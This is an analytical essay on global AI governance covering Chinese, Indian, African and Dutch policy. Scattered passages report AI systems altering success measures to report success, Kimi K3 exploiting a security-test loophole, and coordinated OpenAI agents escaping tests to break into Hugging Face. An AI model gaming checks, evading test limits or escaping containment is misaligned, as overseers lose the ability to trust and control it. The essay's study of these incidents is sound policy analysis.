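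Its stated purpose is cooperation and fairer global governance of AI, and many of its members want access to the technology first. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia: "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." Two scholars at China Agricultural University argue in *What Countries of the Global South Need from AI Governance* (2026), published in Chinese by the Global Times, that these countries most need local data, trained people, competent public agencies and a part in writing the rules. One of their examples is farming software that is trained on data from large estates and works badly for smallholders.

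Some of the countries that critics call excluded are founding members of this international AI organisation, but membership does not necessarily give them any influence over frontier models. Brazil or Ethiopia could find out whether it does by asking for the results of safety tests on the most capable Chinese systems, since China is the member best placed to require companies to produce them.

### Scientists

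Chinese scientists have helped lead the international campaign against loss of control. In October 2023 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, its members proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers.

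Six months later, the first version of the government's framework warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power. The resemblance suggests that scientists can influence official language, although the scientists and the framework could have drawn on the same research. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says many academic debates seem to have had little effect on policy.

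The latest dialogue was mainly about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026), a Chinese account of the London meeting in April, reports the participants' warning that groups with little technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. A Tsinghua security centre had discussed similar dangers with American experts in Munich that February. It then published essays by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Impact on International Security*. Terrorists with powerful AI threaten both the Chinese and American governments, so experts can discuss them without first settling whether either country is trying to dominate the other.

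Other Chinese researchers work on controlling AI. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University, for example, studies how to make self-improving AI safe. Ma told Zhang Jing (2026), in *When AI Starts Upgrading Itself, How Do Humans Keep Hold of the Wheel?*, that AI systems sometimes report success after altering the measure of success. Ma regards AI as a tool and thinks talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated, but still wants safety to advance as fast as capability.

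The best English-language surveys of this work come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. Its founder, Brian Tse, wrote in TIME in August 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Concordia also runs a platform that scores frontier models for risk. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The models became riskier by this measure, so the growth in papers does not show that control is improving. Concordia works with some of the institutions it reports on, which gives it unusual access but makes it less independent.

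### Companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body. Carnegie's January 2025 commentary described the commitments as showing a surprising agreement between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

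AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments had met them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of the Chinese commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can use it as a model, but it doesn't oblige them to test anything.

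Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the developer Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which gives a company some chance to notice problems before everyone has the model. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". Chinese models now also show some of the failures that worry American laboratories. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole to get past the limits of a security test.

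Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, and they defend this partly on safety grounds. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the OpenAI agents' intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. But TC260 notes that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

### Sceptics

The technology site Huxiu has published both sides of the Chinese argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Huxiu's *The Supposed Last AI That Humans Will Make Is Coming* (2026), a Chinese-language article from September, treats American warnings largely as business strategy. It argues that only the largest companies can afford safety audits, so requiring them would keep smaller rivals out. Those companies also say stronger AI is the best defence against dangerous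 AI, which makes every warning a reason to build more. The article is equally suspicious of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who attacks the warnings and whose company sells AI chips.

Two months earlier, Huxiu's *When AI Begins to Build Itself* (2026), an essay from the Economic Observer newspaper, had taken the danger seriously enough to propose rules in five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no new restrictions.
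2. Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal must happen in isolation, with records.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure need limits on resources and compulsory outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Nobody may develop fully self-improving AI without supervision, and every experiment needs the tightest security and a joint international assessment.

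The essay also recommends barring any single system from proposing, approving and evaluating its own changes. This rule is more precise than any of the 2026 framework's general principles, and it would limit a company's internal research as well as its products.

Chinese writers on superintelligence often rely on British and American texts. *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (Yu, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, explains the subject through two Oxford institutes and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of the institutes, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. The *Economic Observer* essay likewise traces its subject to Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The US-centred debate therefore shapes some Chinese arguments, which makes it harder to tell whether a Chinese judgement was reached independently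 or adopted from that debate.

### Racing, or putting applications first

The strongest evidence that China puts applications first is its industrial policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's target is over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that AI competition is a marathon with a blurred finishing line. Ma Jun (2026), in *Generative AI Is Evolving Faster*, reports Wu's view that the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely and efficiently, regardless of who makes the breakthroughs. A government that expected superintelligence to give its owner control of the world would be unlikely to think this way.

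Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

Some Chinese companies, however, openly want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal in September 2025, when the company was already planning to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Thorbecke reports that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry has put far more resources into agents. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has advanced, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, searches for only "superintelligence" or its usual Chinese translation will miss some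 of this work.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the government mostly promotes wider use of AI while some companies try to build the most advanced models. The two activities also cannot be fully separated, since money earned from factory software can pay for a larger training run. *Research Report on AI Safety Governance* (2026), from the state think tank CAICT, describes "AI Plus" as a cycle in which innovation leads to applications and applications encourage innovation.

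It is also unclear how far China's emphasis on applications is a choice. The country has much less compute than the United States, and US controls limit its chip imports, so it would have reason to concentrate on applications even if its leaders privately wanted superintelligence. The emphasis should survive a large increase in the supply of chips if it is a choice, but if it comes from scarcity, Chinese policy could change quickly, and a deal that relied on Beijing's lack of interest in superintelligence would be fragile.

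Available evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing, but not that the Chinese state has a crash programme to build superintelligence first. A secret programme might leave few public traces, so this conclusion deserves only moderate confidence.

### China as the rival in American writing

Much American writing assumes the stronger claim. Aschenbrenner urged the United States to keep its lead over China and expected the government to take over the work. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The Trump administration called its 2025 policy *Winning the Race*. In *AI 2027*, China's progress is one of the main reasons American officials hesitate to slow down.

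Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has criticised this story since before ChatGPT. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with the philosopher Stephen Cave, describes three dangers. Talk of a race can make people careless about safety and unwilling to cooperate, even if nobody is racing. A real race adds pressure to cut corners and could lead to conflict. If one side wins, its leaders may gain power that nobody can check. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence, and that American rhetoric could help to create such a race.

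American officials who believe China is racing might speed up American companies and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials might see this as an attempt to hold their country back and spend more on becoming self-sufficient. Americans might then cite that spending as proof that China is racing.

TC260 lists export controls as a threat to AI safety. Beijing has called some American warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as a way to contain China. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models endangered the country's critical infrastructure. Thorbecke reports that in the same month Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach the level where they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

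None of this proves that American rhetoric started the competition. Alibaba and DeepSeek have commercial reasons to build better models, and they would compete even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. Export controls affect Chinese plans far more directly than essays do, although belief in a race is one reason for the controls. The rhetoric has probably done more to block a joint slowdown than to start the competition. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run Global Times described the proposal as a Cold War tactic, and President Trump, seeking to protect the American lead, dismissed the warnings.

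Writers who fear the race can also reinforce it by describing it. *AI 2027* was intended as a warning, but a reader who already distrusts China could take the scenario as advice to lock up the model weights and go faster. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can fairly reply that if China really is close behind, leaving that out would make a forecast worse. Forecasters could at least say which parts rest on Chinese evidence and which on a guess about what any great power would do.

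### Whether official statements bind laboratories

Statements about human control are easy for the Chinese government to make and bring diplomatic benefits. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and its more immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. The Shanghai organisation likewise gives China markets for its technology and influence over standards, whether or not it improves safety.

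The statements can be self-interested and still sincere. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure no rival can challenge it, so it has an obvious reason to fear a machine that might. Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in order leaves some room for cooperation. Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American government's statements also serve its interests, and the "morally binding" commitment that executives signed at the White House that month has no more legal force than TC260's framework.

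China's record on other AI risks is better evidence of its priorities. To control what chatbots say, Beijing issued binding rules in 2023 that companies had to follow to offer them to the public. Its rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. On loss of control, it has so far relied mostly on principles, guidelines and voluntary pledges. This shows that officials have not yet treated the danger as urgently as forbidden speech, though they may still consider it real, since governments often regulate familiar harms first.

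China may still adopt a binding rule. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Unlike the framework, a law requiring companies to test their most capable models for deception and self-copying before using them internally would bind DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would also give American negotiators something more concrete to ask about than Xi's speeches.

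## India and the argument for development and access first

Many of the countries that joined China's Shanghai organisation did so because they want AI more than they fear it. India has disputes with China, but its government has also put access first. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan (2024) writes in Project Syndicate that rich countries tend to discuss the dangers of machine learning, but that India's more pressing question is how to educate its people. India has the world's largest population, and much of it is young.

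### The cost of going without

The argument starts from what people already lack. About 600 million Africans live without electricity. UNESCO estimates that the world needs 44 million more teachers by 2030, 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and no government can train that many in time. An AI tutor on a cheap phone may be worse than a good teacher, but it could help the many children who don't have one. A diagnostic tool that a London hospital would reject might still save lives in a district where the nearest doctor is a day's travel away. On this view, anyone who delays AI is also risking other people's lives, mostly those of the poor.

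Supporters also distrust whoever would write the limits. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the essay cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%. If governments had frozen computing power that June, they would have kept those shares in place. American companies would have kept their chips and customers, while an Indian company would have needed permission to catch up.

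The strength of the argument depends on what a limit would delay. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If AI could prevent 1% of these deaths, a year's delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so someone who counts only lives should still accept the delay if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about six in a million. Counting lives therefore doesn't support the development argument for anyone who thinks that the danger is serious and that delay would reduce it.

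The argument is much stronger against limits that would do little for safety. A cap on the largest training runs would leave today's models available, and those can already do a good deal of tutoring and translation. Chip quotas and bans on open-weight models, however, could take away tools that a clinic or a start-up already uses.

### "Innovation over Restraint"

India's main policy document on AI is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published that November. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted it around seven principles, or sutras. One is "Innovation over Restraint", which says that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, "all other things being equal". Read literally, this principle only breaks ties and doesn't cover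 cases where restraint would prevent a serious harm. But the committee also decided that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, and that regulators should govern how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. The title of a news report reposted by LexisNexis, *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), is a fair summary.

Loss of control is one of six categories of risk in the guidelines, which include a short passage on how to reduce it. The committee recommends that people review AI decisions at critical points, and suggests automatic circuit breakers where humans are too slow to intervene, as in high-speed trading. It also wants monitoring and audit trails in critical sectors, and warns that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. The ten-point summary at the front includes deepfakes, discrimination, lack of transparency,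 systemic risks and national security, but not loss of control.

These safeguards suit a bank or a power company that uses AI. Like Chile's bill, they would do little about a model that escapes before anyone uses it. The introduction notes that some experts expect AI to outperform humans at scientific research and creative work within a decade, and raises the question of what that would mean for governance. The committee comes closest to answering it by recommending foresight research and simulation exercises.

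The committee wants India to assess risk using "empirical evidence of harm", collected in a national database of AI incidents that organisations could report to without fear of penalties. This is a sensible way to learn about deepfakes or biased hiring software, but it is poorly suited to preparing for an irreversible disaster, because the best evidence would come too late to prevent it.

The government denies that it has left AI unregulated. The Press Information Bureau (2025) stated in December that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems and that existing regulators remain responsible for enforcement. The committee also left room for voluntary measures to become compulsory and for new laws as capabilities grow. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* objects that the guidelines lack legally enforceable measures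 to reduce risk and rely on softer tools such as transparency reports. The article recommends making incident reports mandatory and public.

### The New Delhi declaration

India took the same priorities to the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its official vision was "Democratizing AI and Bridging the AI Divide", according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), and its main aim was wider access to AI across the Global South. The summit also had a commercial side. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost alongside the diplomacy.

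The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven subjects: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Its signatories take note of a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "risk", "safety" and "loss of control" do not occur. The passage closest to these topics recognises the importance of security and says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

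India had signed a text at Bletchley in 2023 that expressed much more concern about AI, including problems of control and of alignment with human intentions. Dropping that language probably made agreement on the New Delhi declaration easier, and the declaration seems to have required little or nothing of most endorsers. The United States and Britain signed it after refusing to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran also signed. An Indian embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, including the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

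Even on access, the declaration promises little. It doesn't commit anyone to supply chips, share models or pay for data centres, so Mozambique, which signed, would have no grounds to complain if it received none of these. The embassy's list of signatories includes twelve African countries, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

### Dissent in India

Ravindran has since asked for tougher measures than his committee did. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) respond to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments. They report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a security evaluation, and that some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face within about five days. OpenAI took roughly two months to fully understand what had happened, and needed Hugging Face's disclosure to do so.

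Ravindran and Joshi still think the guidelines are well designed, but they want independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on who may use them, and mandatory incident reporting. They also want experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". They think the problem is partly economic, because investors have paid for a promise of artificial general intelligence, which gives companies a reason to test powerful systems in containers too weak to hold them. Ten months earlier, the committee had relied on encouragement and confidentiality to get incidents reported, but the evidence of harm that the guidelines called for had since emerged.

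Ajay Kumar goes further in *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard column for Gandhi's birthday ("ahimsa" is Sanskrit for non-violence). Kumar thinks India faces two dangers, superintelligence itself and its concentration in two countries, and cannot be a bystander to either. Kumar wants capability thresholds, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with stricter testing and oversight as a system grows more autonomous. Such thresholds would correct a weakness in the guidelines, since a customer-service system that learns to act on its own may become dangerous while its official use stays the same.

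India has no frontier model, so the thresholds would mainly affect foreign companies that want Indian customers. Access to its market might be enough for India to obtain test results from OpenAI or Google before a release, but not to control what they do in their laboratories. Kumar also wants India to organise other countries outside the US-China rivalry. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) likewise urges the government to use legislation to shape AI safety.

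Others think the government has its priorities about right. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think the spread of AI and its consequences are a more immediate concern for a country that isn't developing the most advanced systems. Nitin Desai, in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), worries mainly about dependence on others. These positions are easier to combine than they look, because a government that buys its AI abroad has particular reason to want to know when the supplier loses control of it.

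### What African governments emphasise

The best evidence on whether other governments share India's priorities comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and thirteen countries. (Their introduction gives the number as twelve, but their table lists thirteen.)

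They divide safety concerns into two kinds. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks grow as AI becomes more capable, and include concentrated power, weakened democracy and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and coded it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and varied for statistical text analysis. They rated each strategy on four dimensions:

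- its tone, which could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs management) or cautious
- its emphasis on development
- the prominence of safety and risk
- the depth of its plans for implementation, monitoring and enforcement

They sorted the speakers into three groups: "development champions", who say little about risk; "governance advocates", who stress ethics and regulation; and "strategic balancers", who combine the two approaches.

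| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancers |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
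| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low | Development champions |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not studied | Not studied |
| Uganda | Not studied | Low | Development champion |

Every strategy strongly emphasised development, and so did every speaker except Morocco's, who scored medium. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Only the South African and Moroccan strategies were cautious in tone. Of the nine countries in both collections, four gave safety less prominence in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap was widest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI.

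Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to safety, although they rate seven of the thirteen national strategies medium or higher. More importantly, they find that governments mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, with almost no sustained discussion of structural risks.

The tables can't confirm this, because they combine both kinds of risk in a single safety rating. Some evidence also points the other way. Kenya's strategy covers data colonialism and the power of platforms, which sound structural by Iluobe and Selvan's definition, and Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's strategy lists structural risks as one of its four main groups. "Little discussed" is therefore a safer description than "absent". The result looks firmest for misaligned advanced systems, since Iluobe and Selvan give no example of a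 government that discusses them at length.

The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its thirty-five documents average about three for each of the eleven speakers and cover only occasions when AI was the main subject, and language barriers excluded some material. Strategies are often aspirational, so a high score shows what a government wrote rather than what it can enforce. Thirteen of the fourteen strategies received the same rating for depth, which makes that measure nearly useless for comparing them. The sample also leans towards the most engaged governments, because most African countries have no AI strategy. Researchers have gone further than ministers, as the safety agenda by Segun and colleagues shows.

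### The nuclear precedent

Indian officials have heard before that a technology is too dangerous for newcomers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Other members had to give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in the American journal Foreign Affairs.

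The controls affected much more than bombs. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied as part of the nuclear cooperation President Eisenhower promoted in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Supplier countries responded to the test by tightening export controls. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting and offered a weaker one. India set up its own supercomputing centre, which produced a machine in 1991. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, cancelled a transfer of rocket-engine technology, and India didn't fly its own version successfully until 2014. Indians often cite the supercomputer as proof that denying a country technology makes it self-reliant, but developing the rocket engine took about twenty years.

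Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty, and some writers there draw similar lessons. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let it buy civilian nuclear technology without signing or giving up its weapons. An Indian diplomat could reasonably conclude that a large country does better by holding out, which would make early signatures on an AI treaty harder to get.

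But the comparison with AI fails in some important ways. The treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a ban like MIRI's would apply to Americans and Indians alike and create no class of licensed owners. Plan A comes closer to the system that Singh attacked, because two governments would set the limit for everyone.

India's nuclear weapons could deter China because Indian officers controlled them, but a superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger India as much if India built it as if the United States did. Unequal treatment is therefore a good reason for India to demand that the limits bind everyone, but it doesn't give India much reason to want an equal chance to build superintelligence. If superintelligence turns out to be controllable, its owner might dominate everyone else, and India would then have the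 same reason to want it as it had for wanting nuclear weapons.

Civilian uses are harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations typically run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while weapons use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same chips can train a crop model or a frontier model, so refusing to sell them harms ordinary users more than withholding nuclear technology does. But a frontier model needs vastly more chips, so a limit on quantity could spare almost everyone else. AI is also easier to copy than a reactor, since a start-up in Hyderabad can download an open-weight model.

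### Chip controls in third countries

American export controls on AI chips mainly target China, but they have made access uncertain for many other countries. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. A year later it required licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, partly to prevent resale.

A US rule issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration later withdrew, would have exempted 18 close allies from quotas on advanced chips. Most other countries, including India, would have had a basic allowance of roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, with more for approved companies and for governments that reached agreements with Washington. By August 2025 India's public programme alone was offering researchers and start-ups 38,231 chips at subsidised rates, according to MeitY. India would not have reached its limit immediately,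 because many of these chips were weaker than those the quota was meant to cover and small orders would not have counted. But the basic allowance for India's 1.45 billion people would have been smaller than the number of chips in the largest American data centres.

With the quotas gone, governments had to bargain for access. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The next month it launched Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals. In *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute argues that the coalition makes access conditional on political alignment, and that poorer countries can only "accept this patron or that one". Schoemaker sees regional cooperation as an alternative. The essay overstates the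 coalition's role when it says the coalition decides who may buy compute, since the US Commerce Department issues the export licences. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, in the week of its own summit, so its government evidently preferred joining the coalition to protesting against it.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which let them train models without importing hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator in Malaysia may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, even if it has no interest in the rivalry between the United States and China.

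The effects could also reach people who never rent a chip. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major model releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has published the weights of several models, so developers in Dhaka or Nairobi who rely on free Chinese AI would wait longer for improvements. Some people who fear superintelligence would welcome the delay. But an agreement to prevent superintelligence would need much the same records of who is using which chips, and many governments are first encountering such checks as part of an American campaign against China. Those governments may be slow to believe that later checks are meant for safety.

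Few countries can escape this dependence by building everything themselves. Shreya Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. One essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, the collection by Singh and colleagues, proposes that India specialise in supply-chain bottlenecks, such as packaging and testing processors. If foreign chipmakers needed India for this work, India could threaten to withhold it in negotiations. *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (Hindustan Times, 2026) predicts that rules on AI will emerge from repeated bargaining over access, safety and public use.

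### Whether safety is a luxury

Iluobe and Selvan take seriously the idea that AI safety is a luxury governments can afford only once people have schools and hospitals. They cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu's blunter view that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks basic electricity. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that technology companies help decide which problems governments notice. They also warn that infrastructure and standards are hard to change once a country has built on them.

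The point about existing harms is right, but it mainly supports action on those harms, so a minister could accept it, pass a law on deepfakes and still ignore superintelligence. The break-in at Australia's Medicare is a better reason to care about loss of control, and wider access to AI can make such failures more damaging. India's digital payment system handles around 20 billion transactions a month, and MeitY wants to combine AI with such public systems. If an agent like those that entered Hugging Face got into the payment system, shopkeepers across India could be unable to take digital payments, wherever the agent came from.

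Dependence has already caused trouble with ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy off from its email and other services after the European Union sanctioned the company, which is partly Russian-owned. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A hospital network that had reorganised its diagnoses around one foreign model would find a week without it much harder to manage, and might take years to change supplier.

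None of this requires India to give up on access. The government could insist on backup suppliers and on the right to keep running a model if its owner withdraws it. It could also require incident reports, as Ravindran and Joshi propose. These measures would cost some money and annoy some companies, but they would not keep AI from clinics or schools. A limit on frontier training is a harder choice, because India would give up a possible future industry in return for protection that depends on the United States and China keeping their word.

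## Europe, Canada and other middle powers

India would have to trust Washington and Beijing because it supplies little that either depends on. Several richer countries without a leading AI company think they have more leverage. A middle power is a state with economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China, and some middle powers sell things that AI companies can hardly get elsewhere. The machines that print advanced chips come from the Netherlands, most of the chips come from Taiwan, and many paying customers live in Europe. The argument is that none of these places could dictate terms to Washington on its own, but a group of them might.

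Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the idea its best-known slogan at Davos in January 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, he wants countries to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on who counts as a middle power. The label covers countries with very different kinds of leverage, so it makes more sense to examine what leverage each one has.

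### Dutch chip-making machines

ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in the world. These machines use 13.5-nanometre light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. ASML also dominates the market for older immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light, and its only competitor there is Nikon of Japan. Copying an EUV machine would take many years, since the light source alone has over 450,000 components.

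If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, chipmakers could not buy the roughly 70 that ASML makes each year. But they could still make chips with the machines they already own, and developers could still train models on the chips already in data centres. Withholding maintenance would have a faster effect, because ASML's engineers service the machines at customers' sites. The Netherlands could therefore slow the growth of computing power over several years, but it could do little about a training run a few months away.

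It is also doubtful that the Dutch could get away with it. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials. They discussed negotiations between 2022 and 2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling immersion machines to China. Some of the record suggests that the Dutch had leverage. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, partly to win Dutch support, and ASML kept shipping for months after the two governments reached a deal in January 2023. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

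The interviews suggest the opposite. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences in January 2024 after American complaints. Washington could also have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology and which one official called a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and no former American official interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

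Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only under three conditions:

1. The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough, including in other areas such as finance and security.

ASML meets the first condition but probably not the others. It makes EUV machines under an American licence, and its subsidiary in San Diego builds their light source. The Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers, so while the evidence shows that Washington didn't fear such a threat, it doesn't show that the threat would fail.

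The current dispute is about the same machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Netherlands issued a further warning in late November, before an expected vote (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). In early December, Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

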